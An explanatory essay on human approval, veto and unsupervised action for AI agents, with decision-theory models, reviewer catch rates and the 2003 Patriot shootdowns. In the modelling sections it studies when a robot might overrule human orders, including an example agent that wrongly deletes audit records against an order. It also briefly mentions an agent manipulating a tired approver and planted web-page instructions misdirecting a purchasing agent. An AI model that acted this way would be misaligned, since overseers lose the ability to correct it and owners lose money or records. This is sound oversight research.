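# Human approval, human veto and unsupervised action in AI systems: what each costs

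## Approval, veto and unsupervised action

Human oversight of an AI system is the set of arrangements by which people permit, stop or reverse its actions. Engineers were already writing about this kind of oversight in the 1970s, when computers took over parts of the control of steel works and undersea vehicles. It now concerns many more people because of AI agents, which are programs built around a language model that can run commands, edit files, send messages or spend money. Anyone who uses an agent must decide what part a person plays in each action. In an approval scheme, the system may not act until a person says yes. In a veto scheme, the system acts unless a person stops it. Unsupervised action is action that no person approves beforehand or stands ready to stop.

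An agent that manages a small company's shared disk finds that the disk is nearly full and that nobody has opened 4,000 of the files for three years. Under an approval scheme, it sends the office manager a list of those files and deletes nothing until she agrees. Under a veto scheme, it sends her the same list and says it will delete the files at six o'clock that evening unless she objects. If the agent works unsupervised, it deletes the files and perhaps logs the deletion.

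### When nobody answers

Approval and veto differ chiefly in how the agent treats silence from the office manager. Under approval it takes silence as a no and keeps the files, and under veto it takes silence as a yes and deletes them. If she reads every message promptly and carefully, both schemes keep the files she wants and delete the rest. But she may be on holiday, the message may be in her spam folder, or she may have opened it, meant to check the list and forgotten. The agent usually cannot tell which of these has happened.

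Approval and veto schemes also differ, to a lesser extent, in labour and delay. Under an approval scheme the person must answer every request, including the harmless ones, while under a veto scheme they need to respond only when they object. Approval can also take any length of time, because nothing happens until the person answers. A veto scheme's deadline limits the wait, but an agent that always waits until six o'clock will do so even when the manager would have agreed in ten seconds.

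Requiring approval is safe only where doing nothing is harmless, because the system does nothing until someone answers. If a disk will fill up overnight and stop the company's order database, an unanswered request for approval leads to lost orders. Under a veto, the system goes ahead unless someone objects, so an unanswered notice may lead to lost files. Neither default is safe in general, and a designer who picks one is guessing which of these mistakes will be rarer or less harmful.

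### Ten levels and several vocabularies

The best-known ranking of such arrangements is the ten levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a study of remote-controlled underwater vehicles. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, they wanted to counter the popular notion that a system is either automated or not, and never intended the levels as guidance for design. Designers have nevertheless cited the levels ever since.

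Most later writers reproduce a condensed version of the list. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At levels 2 to 4 it presents options, narrows them down or suggests a single one, and the person decides. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves, which is an approval scheme. At level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts, which is a veto scheme. From level 7 upwards the computer acts first. At level 7 it always reports afterwards what it did, at level 8 only if someone asks, and at level 9 only if it decides to. At level 10 it ignores the person.

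The condensed version gives the person a restricted time to stop the computer at level 6. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the original three-page table and found that the computer there informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". That difference matters a great deal to someone who has to read a list of 4,000 files. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the table breaks each level down into functions such as approving, starting and telling, but has no function for stopping, although the description of level 6 plainly needs one.

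In aviation, approval is usually called management by consent, and veto is usually called management by exception. A survey of airline pilots, *Automation management strategies pilot preferences and operational experiences*, treats these and full automation as three separate strategies. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, trace management by exception to writers on factory management, among them Frederick Taylor. To save the manager's attention, Taylor advised in 1911 that a manager should see only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the unusually good and unusually bad results. When engineers applied the idea to machines in the 1970s, a computer took over the assistant's job of marking what was unusual.

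Writers on AI and on weapons more often speak of a human "in the loop", whose permission the system needs, and a human "on the loop", who watches and can step in. Luo and Leon-Garcia (2026), in *Agent-Native Applications*, use "in the loop" for checkpoints at which an application pauses for permission, clarification or other input. Some people, though, use it for any human involvement. Asking what the system does when the human doesn't respond usually shows which arrangement is meant.

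*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role. An operator directs the work, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator plans and works alongside the agent and can take over its share at any time. A consultant gives advice and can pause the agent, but the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it cannot proceed alone, such as when it lacks a password or needs a signature for a consequential action. An observer can read the activity logs but can intervene only with an emergency switch that shuts everything off. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which companies use to sort their own agents by risk, adopts these five levels and calls for stricter controls as the level rises.

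The approver ranks fourth of Feng and colleagues' five roles, close to full autonomy, whereas approval is in the middle of Sheridan and Verplank's older scale. The placements differ because the older scale grades a single decision, while Feng and colleagues grade a whole piece of work, during which an approver's agent acts unsupervised between questions. None of the five roles includes a veto with a deadline. The observer's switch is a limited veto because it cannot stop one deletion and let the others go ahead, and it doesn't work as a veto if nobody is reading the logs.

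| | Approval scheme | Veto scheme | Unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| If nobody answers | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead at the deadline | The action goes ahead; there was no question |
| Level on the ten-level scale | 5 | 6 | 7 to 10 |
| Term in aviation | Management by consent | Management by exception | Full automation |
| Common phrase | Human in the loop | Human on the loop | Human out of the loop |
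| Nearest role in Feng and colleagues | Approver, for actions that need a signature | None with a deadline; a collaborator can take over and a consultant can pause the agent | Observer, apart from the off-switch |

Shneiderman (2020) treats automation and human control as two separate dimensions and aims for a lot of both, whereas a ladder of levels suggests that every step up in automation takes some control away from the person. For example, an agent that does all the sorting and deleting on the company's disk, but puts the deleted files in a folder from which the manager can restore them with one click, is highly automated and leaves her firmly in charge. Johnson and colleagues question whether fetching options belongs on a lower level than choosing among them, since whoever fetches the options can also filter them, and a person with no other source of information will never know what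 is missing. Approval has the same problem, because if the agent describes the 4,000 files as "old temporary data", the office manager is approving a description that the agent wrote.

### What oversight costs

The most obvious part of oversight cost is the reviewer's time. At two seconds per file name, the office manager needs more than two hours to review the list, and two seconds is too short to find out what an unfamiliar file is for. She will probably skim, which lowers her catch rate (the share of harmful actions she stops), but the time she spends still counts toward oversight cost.

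Approval requests interrupt people, and a question that takes ten seconds to answer can still break up an hour of concentrated work. Frequent requests also wear people down. When nearly every request is harmless, people stop looking closely at any of them, which is known as approval fatigue. Feng and colleagues ask how designers can keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests. They also raise a worse possibility, that an agent whose aims conflict with the user's could exploit a bored approver by gradually talking them into riskier actions.

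Delay cost is the loss from waiting for an answer. It ranges from nothing, when an agent is tidying a half-empty disk, to the whole value of the action, when the answer comes after the database has stopped. The remaining part is wrong refusals. The manager may refuse to delete a folder of worthless duplicates because its name looks important, and the disk stays full. Feng and colleagues also point out that involving users when the material is too complex for them to follow may introduce errors that the agent would have avoided by itself.

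A veto scheme requires fewer human responses, but somebody still has to watch closely enough to know when to object. Dekker and Woods note that a supervisor who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, while one who waits for better evidence may take over when the trouble is already far advanced. They also distinguish an anomaly, which is odd behaviour in the process itself, from an exception, which is a judgement that whoever is in charge of the process is not coping with the anomaly, or soon will not be. A veto depends on the second judgement, which is harder. In newly automated steel works in the 1970s, supervisors could see little of what the control system was doing, were unsure how their own intervention would interact with its automatic corrections, and frequently let problems grow.

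### What unsupervised action costs

Suppose the 4,000 files include the records for an audit that takes place every four years. Nobody has opened them for three years, so they count as rubbish under the agent's rule, and the direct harm is their loss.

Further errors can build on the original mistake. A week later the agent finds an archive index that points to missing files, concludes that the index is corrupt and rebuilds it without them. The nightly backup then overwrites the last good copy. Each step is reasonable given what the agent finds, but makes that mistake harder to see. Feng and colleagues say a main risk of fully autonomous agents is that simple errors can compound over many steps when no user intervenes. A request for approval at any step would have given someone a chance to ask where the records had gone.

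Late discovery makes the damage worse. The auditors ask for the records the following spring, when the backups have expired and nobody remembers the clean-up. If the manager had noticed the loss the next morning, she could have restored the files in minutes. So it matters whether an unsupervised system reports its actions. At level 7 of the ten-level scale, the computer always tells the person what it has done, so a mistake may come to light the same day, whereas at level 10 it comes to light only when somebody needs the files.

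### Reversibility and the veto window

All these drawbacks are smaller when the action is easier to undo. If the agent moves the files to a recycle bin that keeps them for thirty days, a wrong deletion takes a few minutes to fix, provided that someone notices it in time. The veto window is the time in which a person can still stop an action or undo its effects, so it can extend well past the action itself. Here, the office manager has until six o'clock to prevent the deletion and another thirty days to reverse it. An agent that acts first and reports immediately afterwards works much like a veto scheme if the action is easy to reverse and somebody reads the report.

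Reversibility also reduces the effort of oversight. The manager can skim the list with less worry, or the agent can skip the question, because mistakes can be undone. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes the equivalent for software agents, a sandbox, which is a closed-off working area that limits what the agent can read and change and makes it feasible to roll back its mistakes. The agent works on a copy, which the operator can discard if the agent damages it.

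A veto window is long enough only if a person has time to notice the problem, understand it, decide and act before it closes. Ten minutes is plenty for someone at a desk who knows the files, but useless at three in the morning, when that person is probably asleep. Keeping deleted files in a recycle bin for thirty days only delays the loss if nobody ever opens the bin.

Long windows also have drawbacks. A window before the action delays it. A window after the action avoids the delay but creates another problem. In this example, files in a recycle bin still take up space, so the disk stays as full as it was until the thirty days are over. A person can also reverse some actions without reversing their effects. The manager can restore a deleted price list, but not the sale that fell through while it was missing. An agent that has sent a confidential file to the wrong customer can delete its own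 copy of the message, but the customer will still have the file.

When the window is too short for anyone to intervene, a designer can fall back on a pre-set limit that the system cannot exceed, whoever is watching. The company might block the agent from the finance folder, or cap it at 100 deletions a day. A daily cap slows the damage, so that a person who checks once a week finds hundreds of files missing instead of thousands, but it does not improve the agent's judgement. Zhou and colleagues list similar bounds in working agent systems, such as limits on steps, spending and time.

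### Mixing the arrangements

A system can use different arrangements for different actions. The original title of the ten-level table, which Johnson and colleagues quote, restricted it to "a single elemental decisive step", and later researchers applied the levels to whole systems. The company's agent could read and sort files unsupervised, move old ones to the recycle bin subject to a human veto, and empty the bin only with approval. Zhou and colleagues report that operators of AI agents can set the degree of autonomy by task, by tool and by the organisation's policy. In one common pattern, the agent runs by itself until it meets a warning sign, such as sensitive data, an irreversible operation or low confidence in its own answer, and then has to stop and ask.

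Such a mixture depends on sorting the actions correctly. A fixed list of dangerous commands is easy to check, but it will miss any dangerous action that nobody thought of. If the agent does the sorting, it may fail to recognise that an action is consequential, a problem that Feng and colleagues leave unresolved. It also matters how broadly a task or an approval is defined. Johnson and colleagues observe that virtually any machine counts as fully autonomous if its task is defined narrowly enough. Similarly, if an approval is too broad, one yes to "free up some space" can cover all 4,000 deletions, and the agent then works unsupervised. Feng and colleagues also argue that an agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to earn money is about as risky as one that needs none.

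The reviewer can also be a program. Feng and colleagues define an agent's user as whoever issues the request, human or AI, so one program can approve another's actions. Operators can attach automatic checks that run whenever an agent calls a tool or writes a file. A program answers in moments and does not get bored, which removes much of the labour and delay, but it has a catch rate like any other reviewer. An action that only a program has cleared is still unsupervised, because no person approved it or stood ready to stop it.

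## A model of when it pays to ask first

Asking a person takes time and attention, and not asking lets some mistakes through. Simple arithmetic shows which loss is larger. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a small game-theory model to examine whether a machine would ever have reason to disable its own off switch. The same arithmetic works for an owner deciding whether a machine should ask, because the machine's only goal in the game is to do what is best for the human.

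### Acting, stopping and deferring

In the game, a machine is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which can be negative. The machine is given only the probability of each value. It can act at once, which gives the human U, or switch itself off, which gives her 0. It can also defer, which means proposing the action and waiting for her to allow it or switch the machine off. Deferring is a form of human approval in which the human always responds.

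Take the agent that cleans up a company's shared disk, and suppose it has found one old folder. With probability 0.9 the folder is rubbish, and deleting it is worth $10 to the company. With probability 0.1 somebody needs it, and deleting it costs $40. The disk is not full, so leaving the folder alone is worth nothing either way. (These amounts are only an illustration.) The three moves are then worth, on average:

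- Act: E[U] = 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 40 = 5
- Stop: 0
- Defer: E[max(U, 0)] = 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9

The value of deferring assumes that asking is free and that the office manager judges perfectly. She says yes when U is positive and no when it is negative, so the company always gets the larger of U and 0. That number is never below U or 0, so its average is never below the average of U or below 0. Deferring is therefore never worse than acting or stopping, and it is strictly better whenever the action might turn out either good or bad. Even if the agent were 99% sure that the folder was rubbish, asking would gain the company 40 cents on average.

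Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define the machine's incentive to defer as the value of deferring minus the value of acting or stopping, whichever is better. With a perfect judge, this is the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from good actions, which stopping would forgo, and the expected loss from bad ones, which acting would incur. For the folder these are 9 and 4, so the incentive is 4. They compare their result to the standard theorem that a free observation can't make a rational decision-maker worse off on average.

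Asking first helps only if the manager's answer is related to U. If she says yes to half of all requests without looking, deferring is worth 2.5, compared with 5 for acting. If she says yes to everything, deferring is also worth 5, so asking gains nothing.

### A price on asking

Asking is free in the off-switch game. Suppose instead that each question costs k, which covers the manager's time, the interruption and the delay. Deferring to a perfect judge is now worth $9 − k, and acting without asking is still worth $5, so asking is better when k is below $4. If the manager's time costs $60 an hour and is the only cost, asking is worthwhile only if she spends less than four minutes on each folder. If she needs ten minutes to find out whose folder it is, the company does better to let the agent delete it without asking and accept a $40 loss one time in ten.

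Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the general version of this rule to agents built on language models. The agent estimates how much an answer would improve its final decision, and asks only if the improvement outweighs the burden of asking. They trace the idea to the decision theory of Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961) and Howard (1966). In tests on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, the rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

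One of those alternatives was to keep asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. That rule ignores how much a mistake would cost. The agent is 90% confident that the folder is rubbish. If a wrong deletion costs $40, asking saves $4 on average, but if it costs $1, asking saves ten cents. With a 95% threshold, the agent would ask in both cases.

But Dong and colleagues' agent gets its probabilities from the language model itself, and they may be wrong. Suppose the agent puts the chance that the folder is rubbish at 0.99 when the true figure is 0.9. With k at $1, it calculates that asking would gain only 40 cents, so it deletes the folder without asking. The company gets $5 on average, when asking would have earned it $8. An agent that puts the chance at 0.5 makes the opposite mistake and never deletes the folder without asking. If k is $6, it won't ask either, so it leaves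 the folder alone and the company gets nothing.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also conclude that an overconfident machine is hard to correct and an underconfident one is ineffective. In their simulations, the machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Making it more uncertain than that strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered the value it produced, and the loss was larger when it had more actions to choose from.

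Counting the manager's time also makes the agent's decision abrupt. The agent should ask her every time if she takes three minutes and fifty seconds per folder, but never if she takes four minutes and ten seconds. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, found similar jumps in a model of workers who can do a task themselves, hand it to an AI system and check the result, or hand it over without checking. Arbitrarily small differences in how good the workers are at checking can move them from one option to another, even though they are all perfectly rational. So an organisation that makes review slightly more tedious may end up with no review at all. Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, extend the off-switch game to repeated encounters in which asking and overseeing each carry a penalty.

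### Reviewers who make mistakes

Now suppose the manager is fallible. She lets through 86% of the harmful deletions, which is a catch rate of 14%, and she refuses 3% of the good ones. Deferring to her is worth

0.9 × 0.97 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.86 × 40 = 8.73 − 3.44 = 5.29

She prevents 56 cents' worth of harm per folder but blocks 27 cents' worth of useful deletions, so asking gains 29 cents instead of $4. At $60 an hour, 29 cents pays for about seventeen seconds of her time.

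The 86% is close to a figure measured in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The 3% is the share of all permission prompts that users reject there, which is only a rough proxy for wrong refusals. Other reviewers did better in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026). With an ordinary approval prompt, they approved 55% of unsafe requests and 91.7% of benign ones. At those rates, deferring would be worth about 6.05.

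A weak reviewer matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose a wrong deletion costs $200. Acting is then worth −11, and deferring to the fallible manager is worth 8.73 − 17.20 = −8.47. Asking her is better than acting without asking, but leaving the folder alone is better than either. She would have to catch about 56% of the harmful deletions for the agent's proposals to be worthwhile. An owner who allows a dangerous action because "a person has to approve it" is relying on that person's catch rate, which the owner may never have measured.

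Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also consider human error. In one of their examples, a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch, because the car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler's judgement is poor. At the extreme, a machine that is completely certain of U should defer only to a human who never errs, since by its estimate of U every disagreement is a human mistake.

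For cases in between, they use a "noisily rational" human, who lets the action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)). A larger β means more random answers. If the machine's estimate of U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², its incentive to defer is

σ² × (average responsiveness of the human) − |μ| × (probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess)

Responsiveness here means how much more likely the human is to say yes when U rises slightly. A machine has more reason to ask when it is more uncertain or when its human is more attentive to what is at stake. When μ is far from zero, the machine has a good idea of what to do, and each arbitrary override does more harm. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a bell curve and a particular error formula, and proves that the machine's choice depends on only five statistics,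 whatever its beliefs and the pattern of human error.

The noisily rational human makes most mistakes where little is at stake. With β set at $10, she would refuse 27% of the rubbish folders and let through fewer than 2% of the folders that somebody needs, which would make deferring worth about 6.51. A person with approval fatigue instead approves nearly everything, including the rare disaster, so we can't rely much on results about noisily rational humans when the reviewer is tired.

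*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates approval fatigue with a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for a certain number of requests and then gets steadily worse. With a capacity of 25 requests, the safest policy sent 64% of 125 test actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous actions through. Sending all 125 let 57% through. No humans took part, and the result follows from the assumption that reviewers tire, as Turan acknowledges. Still, it shows that k and the catch rate depend on how often the machine asks. Even a question that takes only seconds to answer may lower the catch rate on the next one.

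### Should the machine ever overrule the human?

So far the manager's answer has been final. But if she makes mistakes, a machine that knows her well might do better by occasionally ignoring her. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, worked out when this is true. In their model, a human gives an order at every step and a robot decides whether to follow it. She knows her own preferences but sometimes gives orders that don't serve them. The robot does not know her preferences at first and infers them from her orders.

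Milli and colleagues measure a robot's "autonomy advantage", which is how much more value it obtains on average than it would by following every order. A robot that always obeys has an advantage of zero by definition, so any gain has to come from disobedience. They prove that the best possible robot, which acts on its average estimate of the person's preferences given all the person's past orders, never does worse on average than an obedient one. The two robots behave identically only if the person's orders are always right.

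The robot can choose better than the human because it has a record of all her orders, and each order is a noisy sign of the same underlying preferences. If the office manager has told the agent forty times to keep tax records and then tells it to delete a folder of them, she has more likely clicked on the wrong line than changed her mind, but an obedient agent deletes the folder anyway. The worse the human's judgement, the more the robot can eventually gain, although it also learns more slowly because each order is weaker evidence of what she wants. In the long run it follows her orders only when they call for the best available action.

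This assumes the robot has a correct list of the things she might care about. Milli and colleagues also simulated robots with a wrong list. Robots whose list included irrelevant things obeyed too often, but still did better than if they had always obeyed. When the list left out relevant things, the robots obeyed too rarely and could do worse than if they had always obeyed.

That could happen with the files. Suppose the agent describes folders only by age and size. The manager has told it to delete dozens of old, large folders, then tells it to keep one because the auditors will want it. Age and size cannot explain the exception. Because of this gap in its model, the agent is confident that her order is a mistake and deletes the audit records.

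The theoretically best robot can also choose wrongly if it misjudges how error-prone the person giving it orders is. Milli and colleagues found that a simpler robot makes the same choices even if it misjudges her error rate. This robot assumes she has whatever preferences would make her past orders most probable.

The simpler robot can also test its model. It obeys the first several orders, ten in the simulation, and each time works out what it would have done if that order were all it knew about her. If its model is sound, that choice should nearly always match the order. If they often differ, its list of features is probably incomplete and it should keep obeying. In the simulations, robots with this check did better than robots without it when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

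Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should aim, in the long run, for robots that decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now robots should err on the side of obedience. The case for obedience is stronger than their simulations suggest, because their simplified model assumes that no step affects the next. In the model, a mistaken act of disobedience loses only one round's value, whereas deleted audit records stay deleted. Disobedience is also riskier when the agent overrides a veto than when it declines an order. The manager can repeat an order to delete something, but she may be unable to reverse a deletion she had forbidden.

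### When the reviewer is away

The human in the off-switch game always answers, so the game does not specify a default for when no answer comes. Another example, not part of the original game, includes this case. Suppose the manager judges perfectly when she is at her desk but is away half the time, and that her absences are unrelated to which folder is in question. Asking is again free, and a wrong deletion costs $40.

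Under an approval scheme, the folder is worth 9 when she is at her desk and 0 when she is not, which averages 4.5. Under a veto scheme, it is worth 9 when she is there and 5 when she is not, because the agent then deletes the folder unchecked, and the average is 7. Unsupervised action is worth 5 either way. So an approval scheme with a perfect reviewer can be worse than having no reviewer. Approval beats unsupervised action only if she is at her desk more than five-ninths of the time.

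If a wrong deletion costs $200, the order changes completely:

| Loss if somebody needed the folder | Approval scheme | Veto scheme | Unsupervised action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | 4.5 | 7 | 5 |
| $60 | 4.5 | 6 | 3 |
| $200 | 4.5 | −1 | −11 |

The manager is equally perceptive and equally often away in every row. Approval is always worth 4.5 because it prevents every wrong deletion. Approval and veto give different results only when she is away. Approval then yields 0, and veto yields E[U], the value of acting unchecked. **Veto is therefore better than approval exactly when the action would be worth taking unsupervised.** For the folder, the two are equal when a wrong deletion costs $90. How often she is away affects the size of the difference, but not which one is better.

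This rule assumes that doing nothing is worth $0, which is false when the disk is about to fill up. Suppose leaving the folder there costs the company $20. If nobody responds, the company loses $20 under approval but only $11 on average under veto, even when a wrong deletion costs $200, so veto is better again.

The model also assumes that the owner's absences are unrelated to how risky the deletions are. If the agent does its riskiest clean-ups at night, the deletions that nobody checks are worse than average. The owner then needs the average of U for deletions made while she is asleep, instead of E[U] for all deletions.

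### How many actions to review

An owner whose agent takes thousands of actions a day may have to decide what share of them to review. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, give a formula for the average cost per action:

T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of reviewing one action, and h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action. β measures how much the harm per action grows as more actions escape review and errors build on each other. It is unrelated to the β that measures human error. In the paper's example, a purchasing agent reads a supplier's web page containing planted instructions and places forty orders at 20% above the market price before the monthly review.

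If β is zero, T is a straight line and is lowest at one end, so the best choice is to review everything if h is greater than c and nothing if h is smaller. For the folder, h is 0.1 × 40 = 4 and c is k, which gives the same rule as before, to ask if k is below 4.

If β is positive, the best share can lie in between. The slope of T is −c + h + 2βha. Setting it to zero gives

a* = (c − h) / (2βh)

and because T curves upwards, this is the point of lowest cost. When h is at least as large as c, a* is zero or negative and the owner should review everything. When h/c is at or below 1/(1 + 2β), a* is 1 or more and the owner should review nothing. Darapaneni and colleagues overlook this second case and write that full autonomy does not pay once errors propagate. With their β of 1.5, it does pay if h is a quarter of c or less. For the folder, that β would mean asking about every deletion up to a price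 of $4, about half of them at $10, and about none from $16 upwards.

The book also gives the wrong a* for an agent whose h is a third of c. It prints 0.78, which fits a ratio of 0.3, but the formula gives 0.67, so the owner should review a third of the actions, not a fifth. The book's figure of 0.08 for a ratio of 0.8 is correct.

At a ratio of 0.8, reviewing everything costs 1.00c per action, the optimum costs 0.99c, and reviewing nothing costs 2.00c, so reviewing everything is nearly optimal. At a ratio of one third, reviewing everything still costs 1.00c, but the optimum costs 0.78c and reviewing nothing costs 0.83c. Finding the exact optimum is then hardly worth the effort for an owner who would otherwise review nothing.

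The formula assumes that a reviewed action costs c, never causes harm and never arrives late. If the reviewer has a catch rate of r, each reviewed action still carries harm of (1 − r)h, and the best unreviewed share becomes (c − rh)/(2βh), leaving aside any further errors that build on the ones she misses. At a ratio of 0.8, lowering the catch rate from 100% to 14% raises the best unreviewed share from 0.08 to 0.37. Less review makes sense when review catches so little, but the average cost still rises from 0.99 to 1.52 times c. At that point the owner should ask whether the agent ought to be taking these actions at all. The formula leaves out the option to stop, which the off-switch game includes.

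The model also treats all actions alike, whereas a sensible owner would review the riskiest ones first. Darapaneni and colleagues partly address this by recommending a separate share, *a*, for each class of action, set to zero wherever the law requires a human decision.

They say that nobody has estimated h or β for a working agent. As a start, they suggest logging an agent's actions for a week, marking each one as reviewed or unreviewed and as correct or harmful, and calculating both numbers from the log. That should work for a mistake that happens one time in ten. A mistake that happens once in 100,000 actions will probably not appear in the log, and if it is harmful enough, it could account for most of h.

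## The Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and the rules for weapons that can fire by themselves

The crew of an air defence battery may have only a minute to decide whether an object on their radar is an enemy missile. People can die if the crew fires at a friendly aircraft or fails to stop a real missile. Patriot, the US Army's main system for shooting down aircraft and missiles from the ground, can be set to fire only with human approval or to fire unless a human vetoes it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing all three people on board.

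### Semi-automatic and automatic fire

A Patriot battery has a radar, a set of launchers and a control station where the crew watches the radar picture. The computer tracks each object and classifies it as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or some other threat. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes how operators control firing. In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only after an operator authorises the attack on that particular target. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator halts the attack. The operator can also abort a missile in flight, so a veto is still possible after launch, until the missile reaches its target.

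Crews need automatic mode for ballistic missiles, which fall so fast and take so many technical steps to intercept that a person cannot take part in each step. In semi-automatic mode, crews would often fail to fire in time.

Patriot's designers took the firing logic for automatic mode from Safeguard, a short-lived system of the 1970s for stopping nuclear warheads at the edge of space. According to Breaking Defense's *Artificial Stupidity*, almost every object on Safeguard's radar would have been hostile, and a single miss could have killed millions of people. Under those conditions, firing is the right choice even when nobody has checked the target. But Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly, so firing without a check can be much riskier. Hawley also objects that automatic mode gives operators few points at which they can influence an engagement without stopping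 it.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s. Early studies he took part in found the firing logic too "brittle" for use against aircraft, meaning it was unreliable in unusual or ambiguous cases. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles, and in the Gulf War of 1991 crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. There were anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, but no crew shot one down, and the Army was very confident in the system after the war.

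In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper warning against this reliance on automatic mode, but it had no effect. Twelve years later, a member of the team investigating the 2003 shootdowns told him that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot". This account comes from Hawley himself, but the official inquiries criticised many of the same things.

### The Tornado

Royal Air Force Tornado ZG710 was the second of a pair returning to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's official summary of the British inquiry, puts the shootdown at 2.48 a.m. local time on 23 March. It was still 22 March by Greenwich time, so both dates appear in print.

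Much had already gone wrong before the Patriot crew had a decision to make. Military aircraft carry an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) transponder, which answers coded radio queries from friendly forces. Ground crew checked the Tornado's encrypted IFF before engine start and found it working, but there is no firm evidence that it answered any queries during the flight. The inquiry board thought a power failure was the most likely explanation, and some power failures may not show up in the cockpit.

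The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still in transit from the US, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio relay through a neighbouring battery, and they knew little about what other aircraft were in the sky. Nobody had loaded the battery's codes for a simpler, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. Patriot's computer compared the aircraft's flight path with the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar transmitters. Those criteria were very broad, covering the many such missiles available worldwide and not just the known Iraqi threat. A descending aircraft that did not answer IFF queries met them. The crew's display showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried it and got no response.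 They had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and the rules of engagement allowed them to do so in self-defence. Their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed its crew, Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams.

If the crew had held fire, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. Waiting would therefore have done no harm that night, but the crew could not have known that. If the symbol had been right, they might have lost their radar and perhaps their lives by waiting. The board listed eight contributory factors, including the broad criteria, the faulty transponder, the missing communications and the routes planned for returning aircraft. Someone with a minute to review a decision cannot fix most of these.

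Sources differ on whether the crew or the system fired. According to the British summary, the crew had about a minute to decide and "launched the missile". That suggests semi-automatic mode, but the summary never names the mode. It also refers to "autonomous" operation, by which it means that the battery was working without proper links to its headquarters. Breaking Defense reports that Patriot batteries were in automatic mode at the time and fired on incoming threats unless a human overrode them. Hawley does not state the mode for this engagement, but he writes that a later change allowed Patriot to "remain in automatic engagement mode", which fits Breaking Defense's account better. The two accounts may be compatible, since an official could loosely describe a crew that let an automatic engagement run as having launched the missile.

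In the British account, a person approved a mistake, and in the press account, a person failed to veto one. In both, the crew had a minute to decide, the symbol was wrong, the transponder did not respond, and the Army had taught the crew to believe the computer. A different mode would have changed what happened if they did nothing, but it would not have given them any better reason to doubt what they saw.

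### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders apparently wanted a second check before any launch. They still needed the speed of automatic mode against ballistic missiles, so units left their computers in that mode and put their launchers on standby. The computer could then prepare an engagement, but no missile could launch until somebody returned a launcher to ready status, which in effect turned a veto scheme into an approval scheme.

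On 2 April, electromagnetic interference created a false track on a Patriot radar, and the computer classified it as a ballistic missile. The tactical director, who was in charge at the battalion's command post, wanted the batteries to prepare to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." But the batteries' computers were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles and already had a target, so the first launcher to become ready fired at once.

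The PAC-3, the type of missile the battery fired, switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the missile instead homed in on a US Navy F/A-18 that happened to be in the area, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

The tactical director had unknowingly given the approval that the standby arrangement required. Hawley thinks the director either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. The order to ready a launcher was meant to make it able to fire, but if a target was waiting, the computer would fire as soon as the launcher was ready. An approval scheme offers little protection if the reviewer does not know which action counts as approval.

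That left only the chance to abort the missile in flight. The Army's board of inquiry decided that there had been enough evidence to do so and recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director. Hawley considers the reprimand unwarranted and thinks the board's reasoning shows hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had hit an F/A-18. His objection is persuasive, because the director would have had only the missile's flight time to realise that the order had caused a launch, begin to doubt the track and use the veto.

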